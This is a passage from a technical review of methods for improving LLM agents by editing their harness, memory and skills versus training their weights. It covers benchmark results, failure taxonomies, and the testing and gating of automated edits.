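Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, propose looking at how the agent fails. They worked mainly with DeepPlanning, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip of several days. It looks up flights, hotels and attractions with tools, keeps track of the plan over many steps and delivers a final itinerary, which a program scores from 0 to 1 against fixed constraints. An automatic checker then sorts the runs. A run whose plan scores at least 0.5 counts as healthy. Every other run gets the label of the first signal in this table that applies:

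| Label | Failure | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Unsupported claims | Nothing the agent retrieved backs at least half of the plan's factual claims, or the agent passed the final check with items unresolved |
| F2 | Harness friction | A forced checkpoint, or ten or more blocked tool calls, got in the agent's way |
| F3 | Loss of control | The agent repeated a call three or more times, used 90% of its steps, or had to be stopped |
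| F4 | Poor content | None of the above; usually the agent delivered a plan and the plan was bad |

Harness friction and loss of control are failures of process. Tian and colleagues hypothesize that harness edits can remove them, while poor content calls for training. *Co-Harness* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it sends failures "attributable to the scaffolding rather than the policy" to a harness editor, but it alternates harness edits with training on a schedule. Tian and colleagues want to choose between editing and training based on the mix of failures.

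The second part of the diagnosis is an identity. An undelivered plan scores zero, so the average score $S$ is the delivery rate $r$ multiplied by the average quality $\bar{q}$ of the plans that the agent does deliver:

$$S = r\,\bar{q}$$

Suppose one log agent delivers a report on 60% of its runs, with an average quality of 0.90, for an overall score of 0.54. Delivering on every run at the same quality would raise its score to 0.90, so it needs help with finishing. A second agent delivers on 98% of its runs with an average quality of 0.40, for a score of 0.39. Perfect delivery would raise that only to 0.40, so this agent needs to write better reports.

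From their experiments Tian and colleagues derive a rule with five branches. The operator measures how much scores vary between identical runs, then the delivery rate, the quality of delivered work and the mix of failures, and acts as follows:

1. If delivered plans score below about 0.18, don't expect harness edits to pay.
2. If the agent often fails to deliver, or loss of control is the commonest failure, edit the harness.
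3. If it nearly always delivers and poor content is the commonest failure, train the weights.
4. If poor content remains after both, show the editor which of the scorer's checks the plans fail.
5. Once a harness edit has produced a gain, look at what the edit changed. Gains from changing what the model does can go into the weights, and gains from changing what it sees should stay in the harness.

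The rule has no separate branch for unsupported claims. In the experiments, harness edits sometimes reduced these claims and sometimes increased them.

### What harness edits and adapters each achieved

Before running any experiments, Tian and colleagues split 120 planning tasks into 48 for development and 72 held out only for reporting results. Their two main models were Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They ran nearly every configuration four times and treated differences below 0.035 as noise.

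A larger model, Kimi K3, edited the harness. In each round it read a report on the agent's runs and proposed two edits to the prompts, policies, tools or intermediate code. The software tested both on the development tasks, discarded any that lowered the score by more than 0.02 or broke certain other limits, kept the better survivor and measured the new harness afresh. The smaller agent went through 13 rounds and the larger one through five. Tian and colleagues then took the agents' own best runs with the edited harness, 82 for the smaller model and 98 for the larger, and trained LoRA adapters to reproduce what the model had written in them. Finally they tested the original and the trained weights with both the original and the edited harness. The held-out scores were:

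| Model and harness | Original weights | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, original harness | 0.164 | 0.290 |
| 4B, edited harness | 0.297 | 0.379 |
| 9B, original harness | 0.323 | 0.454 |
| 9B, edited harness | 0.442 | 0.449 |

Harness edits and training each added about 0.13 to the smaller model's score, and together they more than doubled it. For the larger model, either one was enough, and adding the other brought no measurable gain. For both models, full fine-tuning on a larger set of runs scored about 0.04 higher than LoRA.

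The smaller model improved mainly because it finished more often. On the development tasks, its delivery rate rose from 59% to 88%, and runs that ended in loss of control fell from 64% to 37%. The average quality of its delivered plans rose from 0.27 to 0.33, but much of that seems to come from a change in which tasks it finished. On tasks that it delivered both with the full edited harness and with no harness components, its scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.02. The share of runs with poor content rose from 10% to 28%. Part of this rise comes from the labeling, because a run that loops is counted as a loop even if it would also have produced a bad plan, and it is counted as poor content only once the loop is gone. An operator who looks at the initial mix of failures will therefore underestimate how many of the looping runs would produce poor content if they didn't loop.

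The larger model already delivered 97% of its plans, and its whole gain from the harness came from three edits to a single file of written lessons. Kimi K3 had also written tools for it, but the agent never called the ones from the first three rounds, and the software rejected them. For both models, notes and tools that the agent could use mattered more than rules that blocked or checked its actions. Removing the lessons file lowered the smaller model's score on the held-out tasks by 0.12, and removing its three new tools lowered it by 0.09. Removing most of the blocks and checkpoints made no measurable difference, but the smaller model delivered less often without the check before submission.

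To test whether the content of the training runs mattered, Tian and colleagues trained a placebo adapter for the larger model. They used the same inputs but shuffled the model's outputs, so that each input was paired with the answer to a different one. With the original harness and on the same night, the untrained model scored 0.379 on the held-out tasks, the real adapter 0.426 and the placebo 0.152. This rules out the idea that any training on text of this kind would have helped. The control is harsh, however, because shuffled outputs teach the model to give answers that don't match the input, so a score below the untrained model's is not surprising.

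The larger model also provides the strongest evidence that training can reduce poor content. With the original harness, the adapter cut poor content on held-out tasks from 28% of runs to 5%, and healthy runs rose from 28% to 53%. But loss of control was the most common failure there, so the third branch of the rule did not strictly apply. It did apply after the harness edits, when the model delivered nearly every plan and poor content was its most common failure. The adapter again made poor content rarer, but other failures replaced it and the score barely changed. A different kind of training might have done better, since these adapters were trained only to imitate the agent's own best runs.

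The experiments also don't rule out fixing poor content with harness edits. Kimi K3's reports began with statistics about checkpoints and blocks and never included totals for the scorer's individual checks. For example, the larger agent often submitted several drafts of a plan at once, but the reports didn't include this, so no edit addressed it. Tian and colleagues therefore call the ceiling "a property of this loop's evidence package". When they put those totals at the top of the reports for another model, Gemma 4 12B, the edits still produced no measurable gain, so better reports alone may not be enough.

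### When a gain has to stay in the harness

The fifth branch comes from a second benchmark, WebArena-Lite, in which an agent navigates five websites. Tian and colleagues used 48 of its tasks for development and 117 for testing. Harness edits raised Qwen3.5-9B's test score from 0.256 to 0.344 and its delivery rate from 49% to 77%, while the accuracy of the answers it delivered stayed about the same. Most of the gain on the development tasks came from one edit, which kept the last two web pages in the context instead of only the last one.

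Training then failed to reproduce the improvement. With the original harness, the trained models scored 0.216 and 0.231, no better than the untrained model's 0.256. With the edited harness, they scored 0.327 and 0.331, compared with 0.344 for the untrained model. Differences below 0.064 count as noise on this benchmark. Training failed almost certainly because an adapter can teach a model the answer format, which is always the same, but not what was on the previous page, which differs from task to task and is no longer available to the model.

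This is a useful check on plans to train a store's contents into the weights. Training could teach the log agent to call the parser before reporting, but not what this morning's logs contain. However, the general rule rests on one benchmark where the gain went into the weights and one where it did not. A gain may also stay outside the weights for other reasons. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, for instance, reports that an agent's knowledge stayed in its harness when the written rules remained in the context throughout reinforcement learning.

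### Solutions that appeared only after training

Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, make a stronger claim for training: that it instils a feel for the subject "that no prompt or scaffold can instil". Their agent used gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model than Tian and colleagues' two. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the harness until progress stalled and then started reinforcement learning on a LoRA adapter. Scores rose after the switch on all three of their tasks:

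| Task | At the start | Best with harness edits | Best after training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (191 options) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip (higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Restoring missing values in gene-activity data (1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

In the third task, the data are counts of molecules, which must be whole numbers and can't be negative. During the harness rounds, the agent only tuned the settings of a standard restoration method. The first trained version added two operations that removed negative values and rounded the rest to whole numbers, and the score rose by 20%. On the graphics task, the running time fell from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds, and the trained model began arranging memory in ways suited to the particular chip being used, which the untrained model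 had never done with any harness.

These solutions appeared only after training but may not have required it. "Round the results to whole numbers and remove negatives" would fit in a one-line note, and an engineer who knew the data might well have written it, but the harness editor didn't find it. The graphics example is harder to judge, because using a chip well depends on many small choices at once, and a note that names the right techniques may not be enough for a model that has rarely used them. Hebbar and colleagues didn't try such notes. They also gave the harness editor fewer further attempts than training received, so some of the gain may come from trying longer.

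For the legal task, Hebbar and colleagues describe training that ran each candidate program against the test cases, so the 70.1% isn't a score on unseen cases. They warn more generally that when harness edits and training are both optimized for the same scorer, the result can score well but break as soon as either the harness or the weights change.

### Is the behaviour absent or only hard to elicit?

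Chen recommends training the weights when the behaviour is "genuinely absent", or when the agent lacks fluency in a basic skill such as shell syntax. If the model is capable of the behaviour but the current setup elicits something else, Chen recommends editing the harness instead. Chen also favours the harness when computing power is limited, when people need to be able to read the changes, or when one model has to serve several fields without interference between them.

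To compare the two, Chen gave a coding agent either new weights, a new harness or both, and tested it on three benchmarks:

| Version | Fixing software (200 tasks) | Office work (150 tasks) | Command line (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| New weights only | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| New harness only | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Training took about 800 hours on H100 GPUs. Editing the harness took about four hours and used no GPUs, but it required paid calls to another model.

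The evidence is too weak to support Chen's conclusion that software and shell work benefit more from training and office work more from better tool descriptions and examples. Each score comes from a single training run, and with 150 tasks, chance alone moves a score of 0.5 by about 0.04 in either direction, twice the gap between 0.49 and 0.51. Even the 0.09 difference on the command line could be luck. There is much stronger evidence that both changes helped and that the harness produced at least half the gain from training, with far less computing.

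Chen's criterion is also hard to apply directly, because the agent fails whether a behaviour is absent or only poorly elicited. Tian and colleagues' measurements help here because they need only a scorer and a record of each run. An agent that delivers good work on some runs and loops on others evidently has the ability. One that delivers the same poor work on every run might lack either the ability or a fact, and the hand-written note described earlier is an easy way to tell which. In Hebbar and colleagues' gene-data task, such a note would have had to come from someone who knew that molecules come in whole numbers.

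### How far the rule reaches

Tian and colleagues tried their harness loop on DeepPlanning nine times, with eight models. In the five cases where the original harness produced plans that scored 0.27 or better and poor content was not the most common failure, edits added 0.05 to 0.14 to the score, although the smallest gain was within the noise. In three cases, with models of 2 to 8 billion weights whose plans scored between 0.13 and 0.17, edits added nothing. One of those models delivered more plans, but the extra plans were so poor that its score didn't change. No model's plans scored between 0.17 and 0.27, so the rule's cut-off of 0.18 could lie anywhere in that gap. Tian and colleagues didn't train the three weak models, so we don't know whether training would have helped them.

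The ninth case, Gemma 4 12B, was the clearest test of the advice to train. It delivered 98% of its plans from the start, and its most common failure was poor content, at 40% of runs. Harness edits barely helped, as the rule predicts, but the recommended training barely helped either. With the original harness, the adapter added 0.034 on the development tasks and 0.018 on the held-out ones, both within noise.

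There is little evidence about larger models. When Kimi K3 was the agent, using a harness that had evolved around another model, its score on the held-out tasks improved from 0.402 to 0.451 and it needed fewer than half as many steps. Most of its gain on the development tasks came from better plans, which suggests that a strong model may use a good harness to improve the content of its work as well as to finish it. One of the researchers ran this test separately and didn't estimate the noise. Tian and colleagues also didn't compare their edits with the simplest alternative, repeated attempts using the same computing power.

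A plateau in results can suggest when to stop editing the store. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a commercial digital avatar agent whose developers approved each change proposed by an AI editor. The first revision raised accuracy from 82.4 to 92.1 but reduced effectiveness. The second repaired that loss and raised accuracy to 92.6. The third and fourth added rules for rare cases and made one or both measures worse, so the developers went back to the second. An operator can infer from such a plateau that this editor has run out of useful changes, but not that the remaining failures are in the weights.

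For a model or task unlike those in these experiments, the measurements are therefore more reliable than the advice drawn from them. Delivery rate, quality and the mix of failures will still show where the system is losing points. The operator has to test whether training will recover them, and a round or two of harness edits, including a hand-written note and a new tool, usually takes little enough effort to try first.

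## Writing an edit to the store and testing it before it is kept

Edits to the store are easy to try, but a bad one can harm every later task that uses it. After a failure, an editor therefore has to gather evidence, find the cause, choose what kind of artifact to write, write it, test it, and keep or discard it. A-Evolve (Lin et al.) automates all of these steps.

### The four steps of A-Evolve

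A-Evolve examines the records of ten tasks at a time. Each record contains the instruction, the tool calls, their results and the final error. Four components then run in order:

1. Diagnose separates passing faults, such as a network timeout, from failures that recur, and identifies their cause.
2. Plan turns the cause into an ordered list of operations, such as "create a tool" or "revise a knowledge entry".
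3. Update writes the files.
4. Verify checks them and either commits or rejects the change.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify, which an agent operates by writing code. In 18 of 20 training tasks, the agent's requests failed with error 401, which means a request lacks a valid login. The diagnosis was that the agent logged in but did not pass on the access token it had received. The plan consisted of a tool for looking up how to call a function, a tool for storing the token, and two skills explaining how to explore the apps and how to log in.

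The order of these operations matters because a skill that tells the agent to call a tool is useless until the tool exists. When Lin and colleagues removed the planning step, the editor wrote skills for tools it had not created yet and ended up with no working tools or skills. Without the diagnosis step, it made superficial repairs, such as hiding a parser's crash instead of correcting the parser.

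The editor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, learned from 50 training tasks. Lin and colleagues then tested five models on 50 other tasks, with an empty store, with A-Evolve's store, and with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that saves reusable workflows from past runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed:

| Model doing the tasks | Empty store | Agent Workflow Memory | A-Evolve |
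|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 46 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 50 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 52 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 | 88 | 90 |

Each task is worth two points. Haiku 4.5 gained 16 tasks, which is unlikely to be luck, but Sonnet 4.5 gained only two, which could easily be chance. Some of Haiku's gain came from a stronger model writing its store. Haiku did worse when it edited the store itself. Only one tool from its 25 proposals passed verification, compared with four from Sonnet's 21.

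Lin and colleagues also removed the components one at a time, with Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash doing the tasks. Every removal lowered the scores. Removing verification lowered them most, though both models still did better than with an empty store. The verifier checked only that code had valid syntax, that skill files had the right format and that tools ran safely in isolation. Without it, two broken tools entered the store, one of which called a function that AppWorld doesn't have. The experiment is good evidence for keeping broken code out, but the verifier didn't check whether an edit helped the agent complete more tasks. A parser for the log agent that ran without errors but read milliseconds as seconds would have passed.

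### What is worth writing down

An editor has to choose what to save without knowing the next task, which Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes as deciding "what's worth remembering" in advance. It proposes "dreaming", in which the model reviews its memory to organize it and correct mistakes. A Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), lists four kinds of stored material: raw records of conversations, selected notes, a wiki that links notes by topic, and a short text that the software loads at the start of every session.

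In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 5 answered 25 questions about company documents. Its answers met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and a search tool, and 53% with search alone. With so few questions, the gap may be partly due to chance. On a task where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki had no clear benefit and took computing power to build and maintain. A wiki may therefore be worth the computing power mainly when answers are spread over several documents. Anthropic also found that unverified guesses and old records interfered with later tasks.

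*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept ten and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out information it could already see. It was probably also better at the task, so its tidier notes don't explain all of its progress. Still, Lorica's advice to store what is hard to rediscover is sensible. The log agent can find a field's new name by opening any log, but the log may not show that the field's values have changed from seconds to milliseconds. A note about the change of units is therefore more valuable than one about the new name.

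Models are not reliably good at writing such material unaided. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* cites a benchmark of agent skills, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for the finding that skills a model writes for itself, without feedback from running them, perform worse than no skills at all. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLOPT*, compared skills written by people, skills that a model wrote in one attempt, and skills that their own system, SkillOpt, repeatedly edited and tested. These are some of the scores:

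| Model and benchmark | No skill | Written by people | Written by a model in one attempt | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spreadsheets | 41.8 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.5, household tasks | 83.6 | 91.8 | 93.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.4, office documents | 50.0 | 59.3 | 20.4 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, household tasks | 73.1 | 56.7 | 65.7 | 85.8 |

Skills written by people did much better than skills a model wrote in one attempt on spreadsheets and office documents, but they made GPT-5.4-mini worse at household tasks. SkillOpt scored best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness that Yang and colleagues tried. A model wrote SkillOpt's skills too, so the one-attempt skills probably did worse because nobody tested and revised them, rather than because a model wrote them.

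### Choosing the kind of artifact

Most automatic editors save every lesson in the same form, but *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one of three forms, depending on what the correction requires. A rule governs a single decision, a skill is a procedure the main agent carries out itself, and a subagent does a whole job in a separate context and returns the result.

The editor compares failed runs with successful ones. Before choosing between a rule, a skill and a subagent, it writes down when the correction should apply, what information it needs, what the agent must track, which decisions depend on one another, and how to tell when the job is finished. It first drafts a rule and checks whether it can meet all these requirements. If not, it tries a skill, then a subagent. If none fits, it saves nothing and waits for more evidence.

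Two corrections from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips under a budget and other constraints, led to different kinds of edit. Checking the total cost against the budget is one decision at one point, so a rule is enough. Choosing accommodation is harder because the agent kept picking a place after looking at only part of the list. A rule can't carry out a full comparison, and a skill would leave the agent to track the candidates in the same context as the rest of the trip, with no firm test of whether the search was complete. The editor therefore created a subagent, which keeps its own list and can't report success until it has covered every candidate.

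With GPT-5.6-terra as the model, the agent solved 34.4% of 180 test queries with an empty store and 80.6% with nine rules, three skills and three subagents. Removing the skills lowered the second score by 20.0 points, removing the subagents lowered it by 8.3, and removing the rules lowered it by 1.1. When the editor picked a form without following the procedure, the agent solved 74.4%. That is 11 fewer queries, in single runs, so the benefit of choosing the form carefully is plausible but not certain.

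The test that followed had a larger effect. Qiu and colleagues run the agent with the old store and with the new one on two sets of cases: failures of the kind that prompted the edit, and similar tasks that the agent already handles correctly. They keep the edit only if it improves the total on the first set and makes no case in the second set worse. Without this replay test the agent solved 64.4%, and with the test but without the second set it solved 70.0%. Evidently many edits that fixed the kind of failure that prompted them also made the agent worse at similar tasks, and a verifier like A-Evolve's, which only checks that code runs, would have accepted them.

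### Limiting the size of an edit

An editor that rewrites a whole skill can lose instructions that were working. SkillOpt therefore has an edit budget, which limits the number of additions, deletions and replacements per step. Yang and colleagues compare this to the learning rate in training, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The editing model reads batches of successes and failures, ranks its proposed edits by expected usefulness and applies only the highest-ranked ones. By default the budget starts large and shrinks, so early steps can add whole procedures and later ones make small corrections.

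The software then runs the new skill on tasks that supplied none of the evidence for the edit, and keeps it only if the score rises. It also records each rejected edit and the drop in score it caused, and shows these records to the editing model so that it doesn't propose the same edits again. The finished skills were 300 to 2,000 tokens long and contained one to four accepted edits. Yang and colleagues report that limited edits worked better than unrestricted rewriting. Small edits are also easier to judge because a change in the score has fewer possible causes.

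### One repair from start to finish

*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* documents each step of a repair. Its agent, Gemma 4 12B, handles requests from simulated airline customers under a written policy. The benchmark's standard agent, which has the whole policy in its system prompt, succeeded in 67.5% of attempts at 50 test tasks. The researchers then split the policy, word for word, into an entry document and separate skills for booking, changing and cancelling flights and for compensation. Success fell by 11.5 points, to 56.0%.

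The cause was a dependency between sections of the policy. The policy explains the free baggage allowance under booking, but the agent also needs it when a customer adds bags to an existing reservation. The agent's instructions told it to load the most specific skill, so it usually loaded only the skill for changes. In 40 conversations about baggage, it loaded the booking skill in 12 and succeeded in six of those. It failed in all 28 conversations where it didn't load the booking skill.

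For each failure, a script assembled a pack of evidence containing the agent's changes to the database next to the correct ones, the relevant part of the conversation, the skills the agent had loaded before each change, and a successful run of the same task if there was one. In one case, the agent charged a customer $100 for two bags that should have been free, without ever loading the booking skill.

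The editor was the same 12-billion-weight model, working with its original weights. For each failure it had to answer one question: does the policy or a stored rule contain a sentence that would have prevented this if the agent had followed it? The answer determined what the editor could do. The shares in this table cover the airline tasks and a similar set of retail tasks:

| Diagnosis | Permitted edit | Share of diagnoses |
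|---|---|---|
| No such guidance exists | Add a rule | 43.8% |
| The agent didn't load the document | Add a loading rule to the entry document | 3.9% |
| The guidance is unclear or wrong | Rewrite or delete a rule, or add one to clarify the policy | 8.7% |
| The agent read clear guidance and didn't follow it | Keep it and add a more specific rule | 43.6% |

The editor could write only in a rules section at the end of each document and could not change the policy. To fix the baggage failures, it first added a rule telling the agent to load the booking skill along with the skill for changes. In the next step, it copied the allowance formula into the skill for changes. Later it made a similar fix for travel insurance, which the agent needs to check before a cancellation. After this round of edits, the agent scored 67.0%, practically the same as the standard agent.

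The loading rule accounted for only part of the improvement. The agent now loaded the booking skill in 40% of the baggage conversations, up from 30%. The copied formula probably helped more, because the agent succeeded in six of the 24 conversations in which it still didn't load that skill. But if the airline changes its allowance, someone has to correct the formula in two places.

### Four tests before the rules went live

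Over two rounds, the editor proposed 220 edits for the airline and retail agents, and each edit had to pass four tests. The first was a set of code checks, which blocked ten edits. Any evidence the editor quoted had to appear word for word in the pack, and a rule couldn't mention database keys, or amounts that were not in the policy. This kept the editor from storing the answer to one customer's case as a general rule.

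The second test was a search for counterexamples. The scorer checks only the final database and whether the customer received the required information, so a rule to skip a mandatory confirmation could raise the score while breaking the policy. The editor therefore reviewed each new rule twice, each time trying to think of another customer for whom following the rule would violate the policy. The software blocked the rule if both reviews found one. It blocked 30 edits, mostly because they were too broad. For 21 of them, at least one review found that the agent would refuse something the policy allows.

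The third step was a paired retest. The software tested the edits in groups of up to four, using about 16 tasks that had failed and 16 that had always succeeded for each group. It ran every task six times with the old rules and six times with the new ones, and kept the group if the new rules produced at least four more successes. It kept 27 of 60 groups. In the researchers' simulations, this threshold was much better at catching serious harm than at catching useless rules. It let through 31% of groups that had no effect, but only 0.1% of groups that halved the success rate on half of the previously solved tasks.

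A group of rules can also improve overall results even if one of them does harm. The software removed a rule if some task lost at least four of its six successes and the agent's reasoning mentioned that rule in at least two of the failures. This test removed five rules, including one that had extended a procedure for basic-economy tickets to other cabins.

The last test was a gate for the complete set of new rules. The software ran the old and new versions eight times on each of 200 validation tasks and calculated

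$$S = 100\,(0.8\,p_1 + 0.2\,p_4)$$

where $p_1$ is the average success rate and $p_4$ is the estimated probability that four attempts at the same task all succeed. The second term rewards reliability. The researchers estimated that chance alone gives the difference between two versions a standard deviation of 1.2 points. They adopted the new version if its score was higher by any amount, and worked out how often this would be a mistake:

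| True effect of the new rules | Passes on one try | Passes with one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points worse | 10% | 19% |
| No effect | 50% | 75% |
| 1 point better | 81% | 96% |

The airline repair passed easily, raising the score from 56.5 to 69.8. The first retail candidate failed, scoring 72.2 against 72.4 for the old rules. The second passed, scoring 72.5 against 71.9 for a new run of the old rules. This difference is half the standard deviation, so it's weak evidence that the retail rules helped. Passing such a gate mainly means that a change is unlikely to do much harm. But useless rules still take up space, and over the two rounds the skills' text grew by 69% in retail and 83% in airline.

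### How apparent gains can mislead

An editor that tries many changes and keeps the highest-scoring one will usually seem to make progress, even if none of the changes does anything. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 50 tasks, and an editor tests ten useless edits on them. The scores will vary around 50% by luck, and the best of the ten will be about 61% on average. The winner's expected score on new tasks is still 50%, so testing it on held-out tasks avoids this bias.

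The choice of tasks can have the same effect. An editor works on tasks that have just failed, but some of them failed by chance and would do better on a second run. In the airline and retail experiments, rerunning tasks with the same rules raised the success rate from 46.4% to 50.8% on tasks the software had selected for their failures, and lowered it from 100% to 92.9% on tasks that had always succeeded. The paired retest therefore runs the old rules again too. Comparing the new rules with the original results instead would have reversed 22 of the 60 decisions. Using the same random seed for both versions did not remove the noise, because the simulated customer's first message still differed in 59% of the pairs.

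Noise becomes a bigger problem when a system keeps learning, because an early chance result can affect what it stores and therefore how it handles later tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, two methods that add to memory after each task. ReasoningBank also saves lessons from failures. The agents used GPT-5-mini to carry out tasks on websites, and Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with memory than without it. On 180 tasks on the software site GitLab, for example, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank.

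The order of the tasks mattered even more. WebArena, the main benchmark, usually happens to start with easier tasks. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the average score from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that could be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the score by 4.5 points on average. Users don't send requests in order of difficulty, so the shuffled result is probably a better guide to real deployment.

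Ye and colleagues read the stored memories to find out what had gone wrong. Many contained advice to use a programming interface, although these agents could only click and type in a browser. Others contained advice to ask the user for confirmation, which the test environment didn't support. When a map site failed to load, one agent estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. Sometimes the estimate happened to be right, so the agent saved the method and used it on later tasks. The earlier the agent saved the formula, the more often it retrieved it.

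Ye and colleagues then gave the model that wrote the memories more information: the scoring criteria, a record of which clicks had failed, and a list of things to leave out, such as programming interfaces. With this information, the score on one shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% the agent scored with no memory. Neither method tests a memory before saving it, so the results show that a store without a gate can lower an agent's score, but they don't show that a store with a gate would lower it as much.

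Even a carefully measured gain may apply only to the tasks the editor worked on. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* cites several evaluations, including *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026), as finding that gains from automatically edited harnesses often fail to carry over to held-out tasks. The gains in *Knowledge in the Harness* itself did carry over. Across eight accepted updates, four to the rules and four to the weights, improvements on the validation tasks and the official test tasks differed by at most 2.1 points. The validation tasks involved different customers, but the researchers had matched them to the official tasks in the kinds of request and how often each appeared. An operator can expect similar agreement only if the test tasks resemble what users will ask for.

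For a system already in use, Lorica recommends comparing it with an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks. If the log agent is no more accurate than the copy, costs no less to run and needs no less human help, its store isn't contributing anything. The comparison is useful even when an agent completes 95% of its tasks, because that rate alone doesn't show whether the agent has learned.

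### Does more editing keep helping?

Lin and colleagues propose what they call the evolution-scaling hypothesis: the more computing power a system spends on editing its store, the better it can become. They define the best result attainable with an editing budget $C$ as

$$P^*(C) = \max_{F:\ \mathrm{cost}(F)\,\le\, C} \mathbb{E}[P(\pi)]$$

where $F$ is an editing procedure and $P(\pi)$ is the performance of the system it produces, with the computing power for each task held fixed. The hypothesis is that $P^*$ rises with every increase in $C$.

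Part of this is true by definition. Any procedure that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so the best attainable result can't fall as the budget grows. It won't always rise, because a system that already completes every task can't improve, and one extra token of budget will rarely make a difference. Experiments are needed to find out how fast the best attainable result rises, where it levels off, and how close a real editor comes to it.

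Lin and colleagues' evidence comes from A-Evolve with Haiku 4.5 doing the tasks. A-Evolve's score kept rising as they increased the number of editing rounds from one to twelve, while Agent Workflow Memory's score soon levelled off. Scores also rose with larger editor models, from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. But each round also gave the editor ten more task records, so the gains from extra rounds may be due to those records rather than to more computing power.

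Other editors don't improve so steadily. Qiu and colleagues gave three systems the same sequence of 180 TravelPlanner tasks to learn from, and tested them on held-out tasks after every 20. All three started at 34%. AgentFactory, which saves solutions as subagents, fell to 17% after storing its first three subagents and finished at 14% with fifteen, although it used them in most of the test tasks. SkillOpt reached 77%, then fell to 69% after its final rewrite. AutoRefine rose to 65% after 20 tasks and stayed between 89% and 91% from the 60th task onwards.

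These declines don't contradict the hypothesis, which concerns the best possible procedure. But an operator has to work with a particular editor, and running it for longer can make the system worse. Even AutoRefine gained almost nothing from the last two thirds of the sequence. Its testing also uses many tokens. On a spreadsheet benchmark, building its store took 9.4 million tokens, compared with 3.3 million for SkillOpt's, and the agent solved 73.6% of the tasks with AutoRefine's store and 67.5% with SkillOpt's. Whether the improvement justifies the extra tokens depends on how often the system will use what it has stored.

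## Making sure the model loads and follows what is stored

An edit to the store can be correct and still change nothing. The airline agent's baggage failures, for example, came partly from a skill it didn't load. The software or the model must first find an artifact, and the artifact's text must enter the context. The model must then understand it, prefer it to what it learned in training, and keep applying it until the task is done. If each of these five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a correct artifact works on only 59% of runs.

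An engineer who logs the full context of every call, along with the replies and tool results, can usually find the step that failed. For the log agent and its skill for daily latency reports, the signs would be these:

| Step | Sign in the log that it failed | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The skill's name never appears in the context or in a search result | Change the description or the retrieval |
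| Load | The name appears, but no call succeeds in opening the skill | Look for a rejected call, or remove competing entries |
| Understand | The text is in the context, but the model misuses it from the start, for example by giving the parser a date instead of a file | Rewrite it with a worked example |
| Prefer | The model looks for the old field name with the new one in its context | Supply the note earlier and state that it replaces the old name |
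| Apply | The model follows the first steps and drops the later ones | Shorten the skill, or move steps into code |

A script can detect the first two failures, but the other three look alike, so someone has to read the run. One way to tell them apart is to ask the model, in a test copy, what the field is called according to the note. If it answers correctly but still looks for the old name during the task, it read the note correctly and didn't use it.

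### Writing updates and benefiting from them

A higher score after an edit could mean that the editor wrote something useful or that the agent is good at using what the editor wrote. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured the two abilities separately by varying which model edited the store and which did the tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs), MCP-Atlas (500 requests that need several outside tools) and SkillsBench (86 varied tasks). They scored each task with the store as it stood before the editor learned anything from that task.

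The choice of editor made little difference. Averaged over three task-solving models, the gains from the best and worst of seven editors were at most 3.1 points apart on any benchmark. The smallest editor, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, these two editors wrote skills with the same five steps, and either skill raised Opus's score from 0.67 to 1. But in the A-Evolve experiments, larger editors produced better stores. The A-Evolve editors had to write working tools, which Lin and colleagues didn't allow in their experiments, and writing tools may take more ability than writing advice.

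The choice of task-solving model mattered much more. In this table, each gain is the best of three, one for each of three editors, and the last two columns come from SkillsBench:

| Model doing the tasks | SWE-bench: before, gain | MCP-Atlas: before, gain | Runs that loaded a skill | Loaded runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6, +4.4 | 3.6, +1.0 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7, +19.3 | 25.0, +4.3 | 96% | 35% |
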